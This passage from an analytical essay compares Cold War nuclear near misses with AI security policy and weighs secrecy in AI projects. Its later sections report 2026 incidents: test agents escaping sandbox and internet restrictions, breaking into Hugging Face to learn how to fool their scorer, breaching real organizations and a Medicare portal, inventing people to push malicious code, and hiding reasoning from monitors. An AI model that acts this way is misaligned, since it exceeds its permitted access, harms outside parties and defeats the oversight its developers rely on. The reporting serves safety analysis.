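So the record is compatible with a constant risk of up to about 7 percent a year. Extending the count to 2026 lowers the limit only to about 4 percent, and there is little reason to think the risk stayed the same after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The record is also weak evidence for distinguishing between smaller risks. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of 42 years without one would be 66 percent, compared with 96 percent if the risk were 0.1 percent a year. Someone who initially thought these two values equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about three to two.

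The assumption of constant risk is doubtful as well. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even" (Stigler 2016, *The Danger of False Peril*), though Stigler allows that this may have been too pessimistic. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 percent in each of the other 41 years, the chance of reaching 1991 without a war would be 64 percent. That is almost the same as with a steady risk of 1 percent a year, so a long peace could include a few extremely dangerous weeks.

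Borrie makes a more general objection with a story that Nassim Taleb adapted from Bertrand Russell. A turkey grows more confident with every feeding that people mean it well, until they kill it the day before Thanksgiving. Borrie's historical example is Europe in 1914, which had gone a century without a war on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars. The story is a good warning against certainty, but it would apply equally to any disaster that has never happened.

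The record may also be misleading because only survivors can read it. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each have a 5 percent annual risk of nuclear war, and another 1,000 that each have a 0.1 percent annual risk. After 42 years, about 116 of the dangerous worlds and 959 of the safer ones have had no war. If a nuclear war would kill everyone, every surviving historian in either group finds a record without one, however dangerous their world was. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, and Baum and colleagues cite it as a reason to think the continuing risk is higher than the record suggests.

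How much this problem matters depends on how deadly a war would be. Most people who study nuclear war expect it to leave survivors, who would know it had happened. The absence of such a war is therefore still evidence that the risk was low, though for the reasons above it is weak evidence. The problem affects evidence from near misses much less, because people survive them, so the debate over the Cold War's safety has focused mostly on near misses.

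### Luck or good safeguards?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes nuclear war extremely unlikely. In a book they published together in 1995, Sagan answered that accidents, false alarms and inadvertent escalation could cause a war anyway.

Waltz's side argues that leaders who know what a nuclear war would do will take great care to avoid one. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) quotes another political scientist, John Mearsheimer, who wrote that nuclear weapons "really are the ultimate deterrent." This view has plenty of historical support. As *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) notes, many people at the start of the nuclear age expected the world to succumb quickly to nuclear war, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

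Fear of retaliation explains the absence of deliberate attacks much better than the absence of mistaken ones, because a president who believes a false alarm thinks deterrence has already failed. To explain why no false alarm led to war, Waltz's side must also claim that the people and procedures in charge of the weapons were reliable.

Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, rejects the idea that the world escaped nuclear war through luck. In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful. He described the incidents as ranging from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

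Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear history, interprets much the same material differently. He and three colleagues wrote a 2014 Chatham House report on 13 cases, from 1962 to 2002, in which they thought someone had nearly used nuclear weapons. The report concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals had prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Pelopidas's *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. McNamara also credited luck for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis: "we lucked out, absolutely lucked out, on both sides" (quoted in Hatfield, *Luck in War*).

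An escape was lucky in the strict sense if it depended on something that nobody had arranged and that could easily have been different. The clearest example is the 1980 fire at Grand Forks, where the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles.

The false NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best evidence for Tertrais's argument, because officers identified them as false by checking independent sensors. Luck still played some part, since no real missile test happened to coincide with them.

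Both sides can cite the Goldsboro accident. A switch designed to prevent an explosion did prevent one, as Tertrais would expect. But that type of switch had such a poor record that relying on one was risky.

The hardest cases are those in which one person's judgment mattered. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Scouras calls this perhaps the most serious incident of all, and adds that firing the torpedo required the consent of three officers. In other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine never came close to firing.

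Even if the dramatic version is true, both sides of the argument can cite it. Tertrais can point to a rule that required several officers to agree, and to an officer who behaved responsibly. Pelopidas can reply that the rule would not have helped if Arkhipov had agreed with Savitsky. Both sides can cite Petrov's decision in 1983 in much the same way.

The main disagreement is over whether a different officer would have done the same. If nearly all trained officers would have, their restraint was a safeguard, even if no manual mentioned it. If perhaps half would have, the world was lucky. One or two good decisions are too few to show which is true. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) gives a reason for doubt by arguing that leaders are prone to overconfidence and other biases that undermine the usual assumption of rationality.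 She is particularly concerned about authoritarian leaders, because fewer people around them can object.

Gavin (2020), a skeptic of nuclear alarm, writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. His view dismisses many of the later incidents on Chatham House's list, but it may still count the crisis itself, the incident that worried McNamara most, as a real threat.

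### What evidence could settle it?

Even a long list of frightening incidents can't settle whether these measures raised the total risk of nuclear war, because it doesn't show how many more failures it would have taken for each incident to become a war. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents but declined to rate how close any of them came to war, noting that Tertrais and the Chatham House report disagree on this question.

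The American alarm records give a rough indication of how well the safeguards worked at each stage. From 1977 to 1983, officers held 999 conferences about possible threats. Only six alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. The early checks were evidently good at stopping false alarms, which supports Tertrais's view. But the later checks had only six trials, and zero failures in six trials is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 39 percent. No American president ever faced a missile attack conference, so the records contain no evidence about how well the last step would have worked.

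More records would help answer this question. American figures since the mid-1980s would show whether serious alarms became rarer, and Soviet files might show how many alarms reached senior commanders. Bennett, in his chapter of Scouras's book, warns that any list based on public sources is incomplete and biased. He thinks a better list could still set a minimum for the risk, and he suggests comparing ordinary close calls with cases in which leaders came much nearer to using nuclear weapons.

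Realistic drills could test how reliably officers reject false alarms. If officers who didn't know that an alarm was an exercise rejected it 99 times in 100, the argument that luck prevented nuclear war would be much weaker. Such a drill would be dangerous with live forces, so researchers would have to use a simulator, where participants might guess that nothing was at stake.

There is even less evidence about the other half of the test, how much attack risk a measure removed. To find out, historians would need to know whether Soviet leaders ever seriously considered a first strike and what deterred them. Soviet planners apparently doubted they could destroy such dispersed American forces, which is evidence that submarines and dispersal reduced the risk of attack. It is weaker evidence that launch on warning did, although Arbatov talked as if the United States would fire promptly anyway.

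### Which measures probably raised the risk?

Some measures are hard to justify on either side of the dispute over luck, such as keeping land-based missiles ready to fire on warning after the submarine force was established. If Waltz was right that the fear of retaliation made a deliberate attack extremely unlikely, then once the United States could retaliate from submarines, further measures could reduce the risk of attack very little, and even a small accident risk could outweigh that benefit. If Sagan and Pelopidas were right, the accident risk was not small.

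The best defence of launch on warning is that the fear of retaliation was so strong partly because the missiles were ready to fire. Nobody can rule this out, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' claim that high alert brings "no appreciable benefits to national security" goes beyond what anyone has measured. But launch on warning would have prevented an attack only if a Soviet leader had been willing to accept retaliation by hundreds of submarine missiles, but not by the missiles in silos as well. That possibility could only have been a small part of the total risk.

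Missile submarines very probably lowered the total risk of nuclear war. Keeping armed bombers in the air may also have lowered it around 1960, but probably not by 1966, when so few were still flying. Leaving the W69 warhead on alert bombers after 1974 is at least as hard to defend as the 1966 flights, because the government could have taken that one weapon off alert and kept the rest of its forces ready.

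Sagan wanted the burden of proof to fall on people who say nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever. Borrie quotes his complaint that they rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed." People who want to remove a safeguard against attack ought to offer some evidence too, because removing it by mistake could also be catastrophic. Opponents of launch on warning have some evidence, since submarines would still have been able to retaliate after an attack.

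## What is the case for putting security first in AI policy, and do accidents dominate the risk?

Like the Cold War's security measures, policies meant to protect AI from rivals should be judged by whether they remove more risk than they add. But AI has a much shorter track record, and people disagree about whether rivals or a company's own AI systems are the bigger danger.

### What the proposals ask for

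Between 2024 and 2026, Americans who wanted to put security first mostly called for military-grade protection for AI laboratories, faster military adoption of AI, or a government-led project to build advanced AI before China does.

The best-known call for a government project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the fuller argument that June in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to speed up AI research, so a small lead could soon become a decisive military advantage.

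Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would help with safety. A country two years ahead of its rival could stop for six months to fix a system that misbehaved and still be ahead. If it were only two months ahead, that pause would lose it the lead, so its leaders would be tempted to carry on without fixing the system.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, took notes at a week-long workshop of former officials and executives in 2024. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he reports that the American national security community is "virtually unanimous" that the United States must stay ahead in AI. But he dismisses proposals to nationalize the leading companies as "sheer fantasy," because Americans have so little confidence in their government and politicians depend so much on wealthy donors. He notes that some of these proposals came from people especially alarmed by extreme risks from AI.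 A government project can therefore appeal to people who fear accidents as well as to those who fear China.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, wants strict protection for high-risk AI models, but not necessarily a government takeover. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that if China reached AGI first, by its own work or by theft, it could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power." He thinks commercial companies cannot defend themselves against a determined foreign intelligence service. Secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so a government that waits for proof of danger will act too late.

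Arnold would leave low-risk models alone. Developers of riskier models would have to publish information about them and evaluate their safety, while the state enforced secrecy about sensitive assets such as model weights. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. Features that would put a model in this group include making decisions autonomously and resisting attempts to change its goals. These are also warning signs for loss of control, so his plan addresses more than espionage.

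The risk of weight theft is a particularly good reason to act early, because a company can't recall stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. Whoever has the weights can also train away the model's refusals to do harmful things and run it without monitoring.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, make the best case for moving quickly in defence. They work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and they think AI has made scientific progress too unpredictable for the usual pace of military planning. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions of the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 percent to 32 percent. At that rate, researchers would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years. The Navy, meanwhile, began building its first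 Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. If an adversary's AI found a way to defeat these submarines, the United States could not replace them in time.

They therefore want the government to work more closely with AI companies and to use AI at large scale to look for such threats itself. They argue that unless it looks, it can't know what a rival might find.

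The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, made it policy to deploy AI quickly in a memorandum dated 9 January. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). In a speech described in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth announced that officials would measure how quickly they deployed AI and report the results every month. The department would treat obstacles in areas such as data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks," and a new team could waive any requirement not in a statute.

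Hegseth has a point, because delays can also lead to deaths. A testing office that expects to be blamed for failures but not for delays may hold back a useful tool for too long. Whether he is right about alignment depends on how likely the tool is to fail and what would happen if it did.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which carry out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. They also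 gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 then joined the attack, some after noting in their written reasoning that it went beyond their assigned task.

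Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), but those made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because most already had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. They had wrongly assumed that it would also check how they got those answers.

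The outside report concentrated on one week in July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from it. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts, and they said these agents were often unreliable. Despite these limits, the report is much better evidence than a company's word alone, and the two accounts agree on the main events.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity shut down an internal service, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know what the first team had seen in May. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

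The news led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests.

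In four of the runs, the model Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows. Each time, it eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning but did not stop. In another run, a newer model, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers before the host removed it. An internal research model broke into a third organization but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign but warned that three incidents are not a controlled experiment.

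The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs must have involved Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding and failed because a person was paying attention.

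| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Harm outside the tests | Break-in at Hugging Face, some private data taken | Three organizations breached | None found |
| When the tester noticed | 8 days after the attack began | July, for incidents going back to April | 3 days after the behaviour began |

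Anthropic's rate was about 1 in 23,500 runs and AISI's was about 1 in 12. The gap probably comes more from the tests than from the models, since both tests included Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the agents could solve the task only by going beyond the task's limits.

Everyone involved was doing security work. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were measuring how dangerous the models would be in an attacker's hands, and they had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure this accurately. Fletcher's committee found that nuclear weapons accidents had also often happened during tests and exercises.

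These incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had told the models to break into something and the models chose the wrong target. An office assistant with its safeguards on might never do this. But developers still need such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it.

OpenAI concluded that its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, while Anthropic thinks its own cases were closer to an operational failure because the models had good reason to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic's explanation is fair for much of what happened, but it is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and kept going. Either way, these incidents count as accidents here because the developers' own systems caused the harm and no rival was involved.

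METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That count may include many trivial cases, so it is a poor measure of harm.

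In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarizes claims from more than two dozen sources that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports that staff also accused managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety.

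These are second-hand accounts of anonymous claims, so they deserve less weight than the published investigations. But neither company denied the danger in the replies IBTimes UK reported. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which the July incidents had already shown.

### Theft, espionage and weapons

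Arnold's evidence for theft is suggestive. He cites the indictment of a Chinese national for allegedly plotting to steal AI technology from Google, and an FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. That is about 730 cases a year, but they cover every kind of Chinese espionage, and many may have nothing to do with AI. He also relies on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to laboratory insiders. The report found serious weaknesses at every stage of model development and concluded that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including model weights.

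This shows that China has a motive and that the laboratories are vulnerable, but not that China has stolen the weights of a leading model, let alone used them to do harm.

There is better evidence that states misuse models they already have access to. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. The harm was similar to that of the July accidents, but these attackers chose their targets and presumably wanted what they took. A state that can do this through an ordinary account doesn't need to steal the weights, so tighter security at laboratories would not stop it.

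The worst deliberate use of AI would probably involve weapons, and researchers call the extra ability a model gives someone who wants to build one "uplift". In November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw early signs that AI could help people create pathogens able to start a pandemic, but wrote that it did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival. They warned that this might reflect only the technology of the time. About six months later, OpenAI began training the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

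Their paper also shows that people who worry about security can take accidents seriously. They argue that a rogue AI, one outside human control, could threaten the United States as a hostile state does and might be impossible to deter. They still want the armed forces to adopt AI faster, because they think the country needs new defences against both dangers.

### Has anyone shown that accidents dominate?

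The claim that accidents dominate AI risk is an assumption, and so is the opposite claim that rivals are the larger danger. The incidents of 2026 show that accidents happen, that they can harm outsiders, and that a developer may take months to notice. But expected harm depends mostly on disasters that have not happened, so these incidents don't establish that accidents account for more of it than rivals do.

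Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies have 1,000 accidents a year like those of July, each costing $1 million, for an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If there is also a 1 percent yearly chance that a rival uses stolen weights to do $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm from theft is $10 billion a year, although in most years nothing happens. A 2 percent yearly chance of an equally costly loss of control would make accidents the larger danger again. The 1,000 visible accidents barely affect the comparison, which depends mainly on whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 2, a difference nobody can measure.

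The visible accidents still matter indirectly, because they show that agents can escape from a test and attack strangers, which a skeptic could have called a fantasy before 2026. OpenAI calls what happened a "warning shot." Anyone who thought such behaviour was impossible should now expect a higher chance of a serious loss of control. How much higher depends on how hard it is to get from a break-in to a catastrophe.

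The public evidence may also understate theft more than accidents. A developer can find accidents by searching its own records, as Anthropic did, but a competent spy tries to leave no record. If China had copied a leading model in 2025, the public might well not know. Accidents can stay hidden too, since companies have reasons to keep quiet about them, and two of the organizations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Both kinds of harm are probably more common than the published cases suggest.

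Developers' own ratings don't establish whether accidents dominate the risk. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low," but a company has an interest in rating its own product well. Nobody can compare that rating with the risk of theft unless both are rated on the same scale. A survey could ask experts to divide the expected harm between accidents and rivals, though the answers might be little better than guesses. Allison left his 2024 workshop convinced that no one knows how likely the extreme risks are, or what to do about them. Incidents since then have provided only a small part of the answer.

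Some measures are worth having whichever danger is larger. After the July attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control over model weights. An expert on espionage would recommend much the same measures. Preventing theft also prevents some accidents, because a thief may run a misaligned model without the monitoring or the knowledge that its developer has.

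Other security measures would do much less to prevent accidents. Guards and clearances are meant to stop disloyal people and foreign agents from reaching a model. In July the attackers were OpenAI's own systems, and the attack could have happened even if every employee was loyal. Tighter security would have helped at Hugging Face only if it had also limited what the AI agents could reach.

The argument that a lead gives time for safety work depends on how the leader uses that time. OpenAI's record is mixed. It restarted its tests in July without understanding what one of its teams had seen in May, but after the attack it delayed training its most advanced models. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause testing and releases.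 Competitors can evidently slow down, at least after a scare, but the July attack provides little evidence on whether they would do so with a rival close behind.

### Who decides how much risk to accept?

Even if nobody knows which danger is larger, somebody has to decide how much accident risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organizations have taken over this decision, and that talk of an arms race with China is leading them to accept too much risk in military systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

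Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "risk threshold" for the level of danger above which somebody must act. For setting one, they look to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave the public and its representatives to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Starr insisted on limits even during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and they argue that competition with China is therefore a poor reason to do without them.

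They also think that lowering thresholds to protect a country would weaken it. An unreliable model could lead commanders into mistakes, and an adversary could exploit its security flaws. On this view, a military that adopts AI carelessly takes on accident risk and is less protected from its rival.

Hegseth's memorandum, written after their paper, is good evidence for part of their argument. In it, he openly accepts more risk from misalignment in return for speed, and the power to waive testing rules lets officials act on that. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for now measuring success by how fast it adopts AI and not by whether the AI is reliable. The monthly reports on deployment speed support the claim that the department measures success by speed, but they don't show that nobody checks reliability.

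Hegseth's sentence is also too general to be right or wrong. An imperfectly aligned model that drafts supply orders can do only limited damage, and a person can correct its mistakes. If the model helps choose targets, its errors might kill people before anybody notices them. The department could reasonably accept more risk with supply orders to move faster, but it would need a separate argument for targeting, including an estimate of what it would lose by waiting.

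Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat loss of control as speculation that companies use to justify haste. They wrote before the incidents of 2026, which have made loss of control harder to dismiss, although nothing in July came close to threatening a country's survival. Fear of rogue AI can also lead people to ask for stricter limits, as the staff who spoke to Axios did.

Their account also makes Cold War practice look somewhat better than it was. Starr's limits were for civilian power stations. Nuclear weapons had official limits too, but the W69 showed that officials could ignore them when they wanted a weapon ready. Still, those limits gave Sandia's engineers a definite standard to argue from. If the Department of War sets no limit on how imperfect a model's alignment may be, engineers will find it much harder to argue that a model is too dangerous to deploy.

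## Would secrecy around AI projects hide safety failures?

An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to deploy needs to be able to warn someone who can act. Sandia's engineers could brief thousands of people with clearances about the W69 warhead, but for years nobody without a clearance could press the government to take it off alert. AI companies also keep secrets, and how much that secrecy keeps flaws from being fixed depends on what the companies hide.

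### Four kinds of secrecy

A company can protect its model weights, so that nobody can copy the model, and its research methods, such as how it trains models. It can also hide a model's existence, capabilities, or failures.

| What the company hides | What this guards against | Who might correct a flaw but never hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft, and use without monitoring | Few people, if outsiders can test the model on the company's servers |
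| Research methods | Copying by rivals | Researchers who could trace a flaw to the training |
| A model's existence or abilities | Rivals speeding up, public alarm | Almost everyone outside the company |
| Failures | Embarrassment, and attackers using a fault before its repair | Victims, regulators and developers with the same fault |

Protecting model weights probably hinders safety work less than other kinds of secrecy. Some researchers need to study what happens inside a model while it works, but a company could let them do that on its own premises. Secrecy about research methods is a harder case. A training method that rewards agents for high scores may teach them to fool the scorer, and an outsider who sees only the finished model might catch it cheating without being able to say why.

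Of all the forms of secrecy, hiding failures has the weakest justification, but there is some reason for it. Others could use a report of how an agent broke into a server to break in themselves, at least until the owner fixes the fault.

### The case against building in secret

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against closed development. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability internally for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected the leaders of a project that reached AGI to keep quiet for longer, for fear of a public backlash, more intense competition, and a government order to stop. He also expected secrecy to become easier as AI systems took over the research and fewer people needed to know.

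A few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the most powerful AI systems in the world were aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. This group could not easily ask outside experts for help, since any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

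He worries most about alignment failures that the system tries to hide. A small team will probably find an ordinary fault eventually, but it may get only one chance to find one that the system is hiding.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who examines a model has a 2 percent chance of spotting a hidden flaw. Thirty people working independently would find it about 45 percent of the time, and 300 would find it more than 99 percent of the time. Kokotajlo claims that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. This calculation overstates the benefit, because people who run the same tests tend to miss the same things. Finding a flaw also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, as the W69 showed.

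*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how secrecy affected decisions about the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the American monopoly would last a long time, and he won arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the secret evidence. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard, three scientists on the project, thought the Soviet Union could find good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but the secrecy rules stifled them. President Truman accepted Groves's view in early 1946, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

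Military planners were no better informed. Their January 1946 plan to attack 17 Soviet cities called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year, the United States had around seven. None of the bases in the plan had the pits needed to load atomic bombs onto aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally complained that they could not see intelligence that Groves held.

These were strategic mistakes, not weapon accidents, so they are indirect evidence about safety. But they show how rules meant to keep information from a rival can also keep it from colleagues who need it. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026, with far less formal secrecy, when the leaders who restarted its tests did not know what another team had seen in May.

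Giving a senior official the right to look inside a secret project may not be enough to reveal its safety failures. *Secret Innovation*, a study of national security research, argues that researchers may exploit secrecy even when their goals match their manager's exactly, and that managers may not monitor them even if monitoring is free and perfectly accurate. Its two cases are MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control, and CORONA, which produced the first American reconnaissance satellites. Secret research can also turn out well. CORONA's photographs helped show that there was no missile gap.

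### Spies and the leader's margin

Kokotajlo used to think openness was the greater danger, because it would lead to an intense race that somebody would win by cutting corners on safety. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

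This argument is fair for governments with good spies but weaker for everybody else. A small American company can't spy as the Soviet Union did, so it might learn a lot from a public report on a competitor's unreleased model, while Beijing might learn very little.

Just learning that something is possible can change what a rival does. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), who studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about AI, counts the bomb's feasibility among the most important secrets of the war. Governments hesitated to pay for a weapon that might take years or decades to build. The Soviet Union expanded its program in 1942, the year its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again when the bombing of Hiroshima proved that one would work. An announcement that AI can do most of a researcher's job might have a similar effect on a hesitant government.

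But it is hard to hide a project without leaving a trace. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the United States was working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started disappearing from journals. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out key details. A sentence about reactor poisoning, which can shut down a reactor, got into the first edition by mistake, and officials removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

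Open publication sometimes revealed less than one might expect. American scientists published their discovery of neptunium, an intermediate step in making plutonium, in a prominent journal. The Soviet program noticed the article only three years later, after its spies had drawn attention to plutonium.

Soviet spies learned much more than the people reading journals. In September 1941 they obtained a summary of Britain's main study of the bomb, at about the same time American scientists saw the work. By one Soviet estimate, they eventually collected 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building its own bomb. Ord concludes that even if an AI project were guarded as well as Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, its key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough.

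He uses this to argue against building more powerful AI first and leaving safety work until just before it reaches general intelligence. If ideas leak that quickly, rivals will be right behind when the leader most needs to slow down, so safety research has to happen alongside the work of making AI more powerful.

Espionage also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a dangerous system. If spies had quietly cut its lead to four months, the same pause would leave it two months behind. This is the best safety argument for guarding weights and methods, because theft reduces the time the leader has to be careful. Ord concedes that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, with help from communist sympathizers abroad, so AI secrets might last longer. But he also thinks belief in open technology could motivate leaks today, as communism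 did then.

An AI project can use its lead to slow down only if it knows it is ahead. If every project hides what its models can do, a cautious director will assume that a rival is close behind and keep going, much as American officials did when they could not count Soviet missiles. So letting rivals know roughly how capable each other's models are has some safety value, even if neither knows how the other built them.

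As a compromise, Kokotajlo would keep model weights secret but publish what the best internal models can do, along with a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. He suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company still uses internally. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and he says he isn't confident in the details.

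Ten thousand reviewers is probably too many to start with. If intruders took over one account in a thousand each year (another invented figure), they would use ten accounts to reach the company's most powerful model, although under monitoring and without access to its weights. In the earlier example, 300 independent reviewers almost always found the flaw, so a few hundred vetted people with different specialties would provide much of the benefit at a small fraction of the risk.

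### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of some internal files, and left a small test file behind. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

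Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The public heard about it 97 days later.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody for most of this time; OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by the end of it |
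| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI; from the second day, staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare; from about 15 September, the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
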